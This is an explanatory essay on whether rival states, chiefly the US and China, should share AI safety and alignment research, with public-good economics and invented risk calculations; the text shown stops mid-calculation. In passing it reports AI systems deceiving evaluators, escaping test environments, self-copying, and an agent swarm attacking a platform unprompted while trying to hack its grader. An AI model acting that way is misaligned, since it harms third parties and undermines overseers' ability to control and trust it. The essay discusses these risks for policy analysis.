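# Sharing AI Alignment and Safety Research Between Rival States

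## What would be shared, and between whom?

Sharing AI safety research between rival states means letting knowledge that makes AI systems safer reach a country that competes over the same technology. The main rivals are the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's leading models. Both governments treat AI as a source of national strength. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that both also recognise some of the same dangers, such as models that deceive their testers or break out of a controlled environment. A technique that guards against these dangers in one country would often work in the other, so each government has to decide whether to let the other have it.

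Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Safety research is a wider field that includes alignment, evaluation (testing what a model can do), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), safeguards against misuse, monitoring, and verification (checking claims about a system, such as how much computing power went into training it). For example, training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers is alignment research, while measuring whether it can break into a company's network is safety research but not alignment. A government might gladly share one and hesitate over the other.

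### Five kinds of knowledge

Published findings are papers and reports that anyone can read. In late 2025, for instance, Chinese researchers published work on safer protein models (AI systems for studying and designing proteins) and on measuring the risk that AI agents will copy themselves, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research and advisory group Concordia AI. American laboratories can read such papers without permission, and the researchers cannot limit who reads their work.

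Software tools let researchers do something without first working out how. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built Inspect, a tool for running tests on models, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation built another, Project Moonshot. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that an international network of government safety institutes used both in a pilot round of testing, though neither was developed through an international project.

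Another category is unpublished know-how, which researchers have learned but not written down, either because an employer keeps it secret or because it is learned by practice and hard to convey in instructions. One example is how a company protects its model weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, from theft. Bucknall and colleagues say these measures must stay confidential, but they see room for common technical standards on protecting weights, provided that the standards don't reveal any company's own arrangements.

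A finding about a dangerous capability shows that a model can do something seriously harmful. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had it attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they reported that the model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small and weakly defended systems. The institutes published the assessment online, for Moonshot and everyone else to read, four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights.

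Some research is produced jointly by contributors from both sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of existing research on the risks of general-purpose AI, lists a contributor from Concordia AI and one from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington. According to AI Safety in China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for China's World Internet Conference, with about 40 other experts. That report proposes a global framework for AI safety and governance. Neither report required the two sides to run experiments in the same laboratory.

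One project can involve several of these kinds. The Kimi K3 result relied on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, as well as private tests and the testers' skill in running them. The institutes published the scores and a description of the method. Anyone deciding to "share the evaluation" would therefore have to specify which parts to share.

### From publication to joint work

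The simplest way to share research is to publish it openly, which requires no contact between the parties. A state can also disclose work privately to a chosen recipient, as the United States did in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this happened because both sides plainly gained from preventing accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without compromising weapons secrets. It is far from obvious that AI safety techniques are that simple. A closer example for AI is the American proposal, in talks with China in September 2026, that the two governments notify each other of certain AI incidents relevant to national security.

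Parallel work on an agreed agenda, where each side pursues the same goals in its own laboratories, is more involved. Joint work, where the parties carry out one project together, goes furthest. Bucknall and colleagues call joint work *collaboration* and parallel work *coordination*, though coordination also includes acknowledging shared views. They use *cooperation* for both. Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the European Union affirmed common intentions for AI without undertaking any joint effort. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British institutes.

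One-sided sharing fits awkwardly into this scheme. A state that publishes or discloses something has not agreed on a goal with anyone, yet the same authors count the gift of the nuclear designs as cooperation. The distinction between parallel and joint work is most useful for judging exposure, since joint work usually gives each partner some access to the other's people and computers, which parallel work can avoid.

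### Companies, universities and government institutes

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China has large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley do safety research in the United States, as do Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Nanjing universities in China. Nonprofit groups such as Concordia AI and the Carnegie Endowment often act as go-betweens.

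The American government's specialist body is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. China spreads similar work over several institutions, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies five that share functions with the American and British institutes. One is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry that evaluates models. Another body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, hosted a plenary on safety at the World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event.

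Most of these actors are not government bodies, and most of the research comes from companies and universities, though an exact share is hard to give. Contact between the two countries follows a similar pattern. Bucknall and colleagues found significant cooperation on AI between American and Chinese academics and some between companies, but much more limited cooperation between the governments. AI first became a topic at a meeting of the two presidents in 2023. Governments can still restrict what others do. American researchers may have to check partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, which names goods and software subject to export controls, and a federal committee screens foreign investments that may affect national security. These rules apply to particular partners, items and deals, and leave much ordinary publication and correspondence unrestricted.

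State and non-state institutions are less clearly separated in China. In 2026, the agent software OpenClaw raised security worries there. According to AI Safety in China, Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group produced a framework for securing it, the Beijing AI Safety Institute produced an audit tool, and CAICT worked with researchers from two universities to disclose and patch a flaw. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) says the Communist Party's aims for AI seriously constrain what individual companies and scientists can do. An American official may therefore find it difficult to share something with a Chinese university without also sharing it with the Chinese state.

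### One Chinese word for safety and security

English-speaking engineers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for protection against attackers. Chinese technical writing has long used one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers saw a change of priorities, but a standard Chinese translation can use the same key word in both names. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) uses the renaming to illustrate the problem and proposes that Chinese computer scientists keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao* (安保) for security. The ChinAI newsletter, which publishes translations from Chinese, translates *anquan* as "Safety/Security" in its issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

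The Chinese state also counts political matters as part of AI safety, which adds to the problem of vocabulary. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, describes Chinese AI governance as tying security to social stability, information control and technological self-reliance. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that CAICT's evaluation platform scores a model's answers for "public order and morality" as well as for gender bias and violent content. China Media Project judges key aspects of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

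An American who counts every Chinese paper on AI *anquan* as alignment research will overestimate how much of it China does, and an American negotiator who agrees to exchange "safety" tools may find that the other side expected help with filtering content. Assuming that *anquan* means only censorship would be just as wrong. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document from a national standards committee, names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators and break out of test environments, which also worry Western alignment researchers. Negotiators can avoid much of the confusion by naming the problem they want to work on, such as a model escaping its test environment, rather than the field.

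### How close the rivals are

How much a leading state risks by sharing depends partly on the size of its lead. Several groups estimate America's lead over China in months, by asking how long ago the best American models performed as well as a given Chinese model does now. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and collects its studies of freely downloadable models under the title *Open-weight models*. CAISI publishes assessments of individual Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers hacking and other cyber tasks.

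| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, general capability, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, several subjects, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed frontier, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
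| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models openly, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out, so comparing open models with closed ones overlaps with comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons still differ, because OpenAI and Google have released open models and Alibaba keeps some of its own closed. The GLM models in the table come from Zhipu.

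UK AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, but warned that it had tested only cyber capabilities and that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro support that warning. It matched a model released five months earlier on UK AISI's short cyber tasks, but CAISI, which tested several subjects, placed it about eight months behind. UK AISI added that it had probably underrated the open models slightly because it had made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

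Later reports disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is shrinking or growing. China Daily, a state newspaper, wrote in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the difference in performance had shrunk to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to rented American chips and American developers were making distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is a difference in scores and the second is a projected lag in time. Based on the measured figures, a lag of roughly half a year is a fair working estimate, though it varies a good deal by task.

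No one has settled how large a lead a state would need to feel comfortable sharing. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to slow its own development, and none had a clear answer.

Supporters of sharing, such as Xiao in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, regard safety as one of the few areas where the United States and China can still work together constructively, and they expect both to gain from fewer accidents and less misuse. Opponents answer that when a rival is only months behind, cooperation could speed up AI development everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets or create openings for sabotage. The two sides disagree about which of these effects are larger, and whether the answer differs between published papers and a company's unpublished methods.

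## Is safety knowledge a global public good?

Supporters of sharing often call AI safety a global public good. Scientists from China and the West did so after meeting in Venice in 2024, as Gardels reports in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The phrase comes from economics and describes goods that countries tend to produce too little of. With some of these goods, a country can protect itself by helping others, even its rivals.

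Economists call a good public if it is *non-rival*, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and *non-excludable*, meaning nobody can practically stop others from benefiting. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives the example of star-gazing. One person watching a meteor shower doesn't reduce what others can see, and if a town dims its lights, everyone there sees more. A public good is global if its benefits reach every country, as those of a stable climate do.

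Many goods have only one of the two properties. Fish in the open sea are non-excludable but rival, since a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. A streaming service is non-rival but excludable, because the company can cut off people who don't pay. Economists call this a club good.

### Which kinds of safety knowledge qualify

| What one side might share | Does use by one leave less for others? | Can the holder keep others out? |
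|---|---|---|
| Published method | No | No |
| Open-source testing tool | No | No |
| Company's secret method | No | Yes, while it stays secret |
| Unpublished finding about a dangerous capability | No | Yes, until someone else finds it |
| Results of joint research | No | Only if the partners don't publish |
| Experts' time | Yes | Yes |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes |

A published method meets both tests for a public good. If researchers at Tsinghua post a way of detecting models that deceive their evaluators, a laboratory in California can use it and Tsinghua still has it. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists knowledge as a public good alongside street lighting and clean air. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) classifies academic journals as club goods, presumably because publishers can charge for access. This matters little in AI,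 because researchers usually post their papers for free.

A trade secret is non-rival but excludable. One company's method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests might work just as well at another company, but the first can keep it to itself. The same goes for bad news. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and Barrett notes that this prevented other countries from defending themselves. Telling them would not have reduced what China knew about the outbreak.

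Governments can also make a good excludable, for example by requiring licences to fish in waters that were once open to all. According to MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026), American officials now use export controls to decide who may use the best American models, and China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If either government restricted safety methods in the same way, it would turn them into club goods.

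Computing power and experts' time are rival. An engineer who spends a month helping a foreign laboratory install a monitoring system can't spend that month at home. Sharing complicated techniques often takes experts' time, because people have to teach them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Publishing a paper doesn't require that cooperation or trust.

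These definitions leave out competition. Two companies can use the same method without getting in each other's way, but the one that invented it loses any advantage it had from being the only user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, says that some safety advances give hardly any competitive edge and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. The comparison suits incident reports and testing standards better than it suits methods that also make a model more useful to customers.

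Safety is a public good even when the knowledge behind it is secret. As *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, people don't have to pay to benefit from the safe operation of an AI system, and there's no limit on how many can benefit. If a company uses a secret technique to prevent a worldwide accident, it protects its rivals as well as itself, but they still can't use the technique to prevent accidents of their own.

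### Why countries and companies do too little

A country that pays for a public good receives only part of the benefit, and countries that pay nothing still receive their share. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay, which economists call free-riding. A national government can get around this by taxing everyone, but there is no world government to do the same. Barrett therefore argues that global public goods have to rely on countries volunteering.

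A country will sometimes fund a global public good by itself because its own benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research programme costs $10 million and would be worth $6 million to the United States, $5 million to China and $3 million to everyone else. The programme would be worth $14 million to the world, but no country would pay for it alone. If it were worth $12 million to the United States, the Americans would have reason to pay for all of it, whether or not anyone else contributed. Barrett gives polio vaccines as an example, since the United States stood to gain enough by itself to justify developing them.

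Research is especially open to free-riding because ideas are easy to copy. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that, for this reason, private investors put less money into inventions than society would like. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) applies this argument to AI companies and proposes that they release small versions of their models for outside researchers to study.

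The shortage should be worse for exploratory safety research than for work that improves a company's own products. A company has plenty of reason to stop its chatbot from giving customers wrong answers. It has less reason to fund research on questions such as why models learn to deceive, which has high upfront costs and may help its competitors just as much. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds strong grounds to suspect an undersupply of exploratory safety research for these reasons. Companies can recover more of their spending if customers pay more for safer products, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* treats the strength of this effect as an open question.

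Government budgets provide some evidence of a shortage. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article from November 2026, the main American testing centre has $15 million a year and its British counterpart nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. The budgets exclude company spending on safety. They also don't fit the simple theory very well, since it predicts that the country with more at stake will spend more. Politics probably explains part of the difference.

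Rivalry makes free-riding worse. A country that funds safety bears the expense and may also fall behind a rival that spends the same money on capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. In its model, it is rational for states that don't cooperate to give up verification to keep their relative capability. The paper proposes a coalition of democracies that would open their markets only to AI services that meet verifiable safety standards. Sharing safety research could complement this pressure on a rival by helping it meet the standards more cheaply.

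A duty to share could reduce the supply of research. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies might invest less in safety if everyone expected them to bear the costs and give away the results. This is a smaller problem for government-funded research, since the researchers don't need to recover their costs from sales.

### Best efforts, sums and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how contributions combine. Barrett distinguishes three types. For a *best-shot* good, only the largest contribution counts. For a *summation* good, the total counts. For a *weakest-link* good, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. His book *Why cooperate?* calls the first two "single best efforts" and "aggregate efforts".

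Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* gives an example of each type. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country could save everyone by deflecting it. Slowing climate change depends on the world's total emissions, so many countries have to cut theirs. Eradicating smallpox required every country to eliminate it, because a single remaining outbreak could have spread the disease again. The last case of endemic smallpox was in Somalia in 1977.

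Discovering a safety method resembles a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has the method, nobody else needs to discover it. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin developed polio vaccines in the United States, and doctors then used them around the world. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that AI equivalents might include breakthroughs in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system will behave as specified) or in making models more robust.

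Barrett says that developing new energy technologies is not a best-shot good and that countries need to cooperate on the basic research. Alignment may be similar, with progress coming from many small improvements in different laboratories. In that case, both sides would gain from sharing partial results early.

Applying a safety method everywhere is closer to a weakest-link good. If an accident at one careless developer can harm the whole world, other developers' care offers limited protection. Each country therefore has a reason to help whoever is least safe. In *Book Review* (2009), an assessment of Barrett's book, Anomaly argues more generally that weakest-link goods give every nation a reason to support the development and stability of the others.

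According to Barrett's chapter, international assistance of about $100 million over a decade for smallpox eradication produced benefits of about $1.35 billion a year. Some poor countries couldn't have eliminated the disease without it. Yet voluntary contributions were small, and the campaign nearly failed even though every country stood to gain. The donors also didn't have to worry that a rival would use the vaccine to get ahead of them, whereas a government sharing AI methods might.

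### An example with two developers

The benefit of a safety method can depend heavily on which developer uses it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one developer has a 10% chance each year of causing a global accident and another has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%. Now suppose that someone discovers a method that halves the risk for any developer that uses it.

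| Who uses the method | Riskier developer | Safer developer | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| Safer developer only | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Riskier developer only | 5% | 2% | 6.9% |
| Both | 5% | 1% | about 6% |

The method reduces the joint risk over five times as much when the riskier developer uses it as when the safer one does. Because the method is non-rival, a safer developer that discovers it can share it and still use it. Sharing it results in a joint risk of about 6%, compared with 10.9% if the safer developer keeps it to itself.

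This isn't a pure weakest-link good, in which improving the safer developer would achieve nothing. Here it lowers the joint risk by 0.9 percentage points. When the individual risks are small, the joint risk is close to their sum, so the riskier developer matters more only because halving a large risk removes more than halving a small one. If the method instead took one percentage point off either developer's risk, the joint risk would fall to 10.8% or 10.9%, and it would hardly matter which developer used it.

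The result also depends on whether the rival adopts the method and whether the method works on the rival's models. If the chance of both were only one in five, sharing would lower the expected joint risk by about one percentage point, roughly what the safer developer gains by using the method.

Another assumption is that accidents cross borders. If the two developers are in different countries, some of the riskier one's accidents may not reach the safer one's country. Halving the rival's risk would still protect that country more than halving the risk at home, as long as more than one in five of the rival's accidents reached it. That seems likely for a worldwide computer worm or an engineered disease, but it may not be for a failure inside one country's hospitals or power grid.

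The calculation leaves out several other possibilities. The rival might take more risks once it has better protection, or the method might help it build more powerful models. If both developers relied on a method with a hidden flaw, they could fail together, so their risks would not be independent. The calculation also covers only two developers. If a third had a 10% risk and did not adopt the method, the joint chance would be about 15% even after the other two had adopted it.

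The arithmetic does not show which country is riskier. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) refers to an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 was less reliable than American models at refusing requests to make bioweapons. Both findings give some reason for concern about Chinese developers, but neither is an estimate of the chance of a global accident. If American developers were the riskier ones, the United States would have even more reason to want China to share its methods.

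### What the public-good label offers, and its limits

Blomquist and colleagues published the most detailed study of the "global public good" label in March 2025. Its sixteen authors come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, including Tsinghua and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, and they don't all endorse every point in it. The paper argues that the knowledge produced by safety research is often clearly a public good, and that safety measures tend to protect people well beyond the country that developed them.

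They see several uses for the label "global public good". It gives governments a reason to cooperate that fits their national interests, and it supports public spending where companies would spend too little. It also suggests that a great power might supply safety for selfish reasons and still benefit everyone, for instance by setting standards that other countries follow. Nuclear safety developed partly this way. After the Three Mile Island accident, the United States improved its own rules, and these changes later contributed to international standards.

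The paper gives equal attention to what could go wrong. A handful of companies and states build the most advanced AI, and calling safety everyone's responsibility could leave them less accountable than they should be. Developing countries may fear that safety requirements will slow their access to the technology, much as they feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. Companies might also describe work on capabilities as safety research to make it look better, which the paper calls "safety-washing".

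Their reservation most relevant to sharing between rivals is that some safety research also improves capabilities. They think monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms can be clearly separated from capability work, but that technical alignment research remains tightly coupled with it. The public-good argument is therefore easier to make for a shutdown mechanism than for alignment research, even though alignment is what many supporters of sharing most want to spread. The authors suggest that trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure might allow some sharing without revealing sensitive details. They do not recommend a policy, but list questions for further research, including how far calling something a global public good has led countries to act together.

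### Disagreement about what counts as safe

Calling safety a public good assumes people agree on what safety is, but *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, can also cover political control when used in policy. Anomaly raises a similar objection to parts of Barrett's book. He says the idea of a public good is appealing because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial, whatever their moral views. He thinks Barrett stretches the idea too far by including bans on therapeutic cloning, since many people don't oppose such cloning.

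Others doubt that the word "safety" covers enough. Deepak P. argues in *AI Safety* (2024) that it can give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety" while leaving deeper social harms unaddressed. Blomquist and colleagues compared four international statements from 2024 and found that the Venice scientists defined safety mainly through technical measures against catastrophe, while a Chinese report released at the World AI Conference treated it as one part of governance, alongside reliability and fairness.

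Supporters can reply that two countries can want protection from the same accident even if they define safety differently. MacCarthy and Schonander say that American and Chinese experts already share a very general understanding of AI's harmful uses and reasonable countermeasures, such as keeping AI agents inside safe environments. The Korea Times says that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, which brings it closer to Western concerns. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) claims a much wider consensus around a "People-Centered and AI for Good" approach, but that phrase is so broad that governments could accept it and still disagree about almost any particular tool.

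The reply works for methods that both governments would probably welcome, such as better ways to contain a model during testing, but not for a filter on political speech, which one side would consider harmful. A method that makes a model follow its operator's orders is harder to classify, since each government would want it for its own models but might not want the other to have it.

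## Is a rival's controllable AI better than its uncontrollable AI?

A method that makes an AI model follow orders reduces the chance of an accident, but it also makes the model a more reliable tool for its operator, whatever the operator's aims. Whether a state should give a rival such a method depends on whether an AI system the rival can't control would be worse for everyone else than one it can. An uncontrollable system pursues something its operator didn't order, and the operator can't correct or stop it.

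*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, identifies two major risks, which are humans losing control of AI systems and one person or company gaining too much power. Alignment research addresses the first risk but does nothing by itself to spread power more widely. Because a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys, alignment research could also help someone concentrate power.

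### Why a controlled system might be safer

An uncontrolled system can harm anyone, including the people who built it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a botnet would almost certainly also harm the country where it started.

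Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post reproduced in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). If that happened, it would make no difference whose laboratory had made the mistake.

A controlled AI system has an operator whom other countries can influence. They can threaten to retaliate, offer something in return for restraint, or negotiate limits and verify compliance. Threats can work because a government has cities, an economy and its own survival to lose. An AI system that has escaped its developers may have nothing that anyone can threaten, and there may be nobody with the authority to make it keep a promise.

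The United States applied similar reasoning when it shared Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. It still faced a hostile nuclear arsenal afterwards, but unauthorised use was less likely. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the Soviet Union already had weapons it could use. A country with an unreliable AI system may not have a usable weapon, and help with controlling the system could give it one.

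A controlled AI is easier to deter than a runaway one mainly because it has an operator who can be deterred, but deterring an operator isn't easy either. A country can only retaliate if it knows who attacked it, and Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Bargaining during a crisis also requires being able to reach the other side. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

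Countries that distrust each other may still want the same protection. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the American proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust". It only requires them to acknowledge some shared vulnerabilities. Smith wants to go further and make China "properly scared" of AI.

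Chinese regulators already address loss of control in their guidance. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig*, a Swedish article that draws on Reuters, reports that their 2024 framework did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control. China's own interest in controlling AI makes cooperation more plausible. It also means China would probably do some of the safety research without American help, so sharing might change less than supporters hope.

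### Why control might make matters worse

Control prevents accidents, but it doesn't limit what an operator does on purpose. A government could use reliable AI to guide drones, break into another country's power grid or watch its own citizens. If its AI were too unreliable for these uses, a rival that supplied better alignment methods would help make them possible.

Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (June 2026) describes the dangers of Chinese AI that works as intended. The report, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, covers seven leading Chinese developers. Remler concludes that the gravest risks come less from the technology than from the one-party state behind it. In his view, the Chinese Communist Party uses AI to strengthen its army, control information and make other countries economically dependent on China.

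His examples depend on models doing what their operators ask. Leaked documents describe a Beijing company, GoLaxy, that used a DeepSeek-powered system to build psychological profiles and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its clients included the Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. Another leak, from a server linked to Baidu, contained instructions for models to sort online content into 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring services". Beihang University, a research partner of the military, has filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions.

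Remler also criticises members of the AI safety community who want to cooperate with Beijing on shared risks. He calls their position "willfully ignorant" of how the Party uses AI safety as an instrument of state power, though he leaves open whether the position has merit on narrow technical questions. His six recommendations mostly concern testing Chinese models, publishing the results and working with allies, and none is to withhold safety research.

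Remler's report gives good reasons to expect serious harm from controlled Chinese AI, but it doesn't compare that harm with the harm an uncontrolled system could do. He largely sets aside uncontrolled autonomous behaviour because it may not be unique to China and other researchers study it. Someone could accept all his evidence and still think an uncontrolled system would be worse.

### Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead

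Amodei worries about a rival's AI whether or not the rival can control it. In September 2026 he agreed with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that projects associated with the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he says, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

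He doesn't say which outcome would be worse. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he wants to keep restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but thinks "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He already feared obedient AI in the wrong hands in January, when he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

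Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. To turn a better model into an air force, China would also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and its drones would have to defeat American countermeasures. Bauschard therefore asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. These are reasonable questions, and the answers could greatly change estimates of the harm from a controlled Chinese system.

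He also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would not. This criticism is less persuasive, because Amodei mentions the alignment risks first and discusses military domination as what could happen if Chinese developers avoid them.

*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection, that authoritarianism is internal to a country and doesn't show that the country threatens others. Amodei concedes that Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. An American official who counts only harm to Americans will therefore consider a controlled Chinese system less harmful than an official who also counts harm to people in China would.

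### The same fears in China

Chinese authors have similar worries about American AI. In September 2026, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his blog that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which he said would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that several prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically.

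Liu fears a future in which AI works as intended, but a few technology companies hold most resources and use the best systems while everyone else has weak ones. Making Claude more obedient to Anthropic would not reassure him. He would prefer to give everyone cheap, open access to the most capable AI, which would make it harder for anyone to control how people use it.

The Chinese government's concerns are more military. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as risks to China's critical infrastructure. Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. According to Shorouk News' *رئيس الاستخبارات الصينية يحذر*, Chen also said the war between the United States and Iran had shown that AI now plays a pivotal role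 in conflict and that the more technologically advanced side has the advantage. To show how quickly AI can help an army, Remler cites reports that Claude assisted with targeting for strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the same war.

Chen warned that countries with an advantage in AI might impose technology controls in the name of national security and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He did not discuss AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, is quoted in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) as saying that Beijing views AI safety in terms of rivalry and won't trade political security for an international agreement.

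If each government thinks the other's obedient AI would be almost as dangerous as an uncontrollable one, neither has much to gain from making the other's AI more obedient. Exchanging safety research could still appeal to both, because each would receive methods that reduce the risk from its own systems.

### Putting numbers on the choice

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on these judgments. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival builds a strategically decisive system, one powerful enough to give its owner a lasting advantage over everyone else. Our loss is 100 if the rival loses control of the system and 40 if the rival keeps control. The rival has a 30% chance of losing control without our safety methods and a 20% chance with them.

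The expected loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by how likely each one is:

expected loss = *p* × [*q* × *U* + (1 − *q*) × *C*]

Here *p* is the rival's chance of building the system, *q* is the chance that the rival then loses control of it, *U* is the loss from an uncontrolled system and *C* is the loss from a controlled one.

- Without sharing, the expected loss is 0.5 × (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40) = 29.
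- With sharing, it is 0.5 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 40) = 26.

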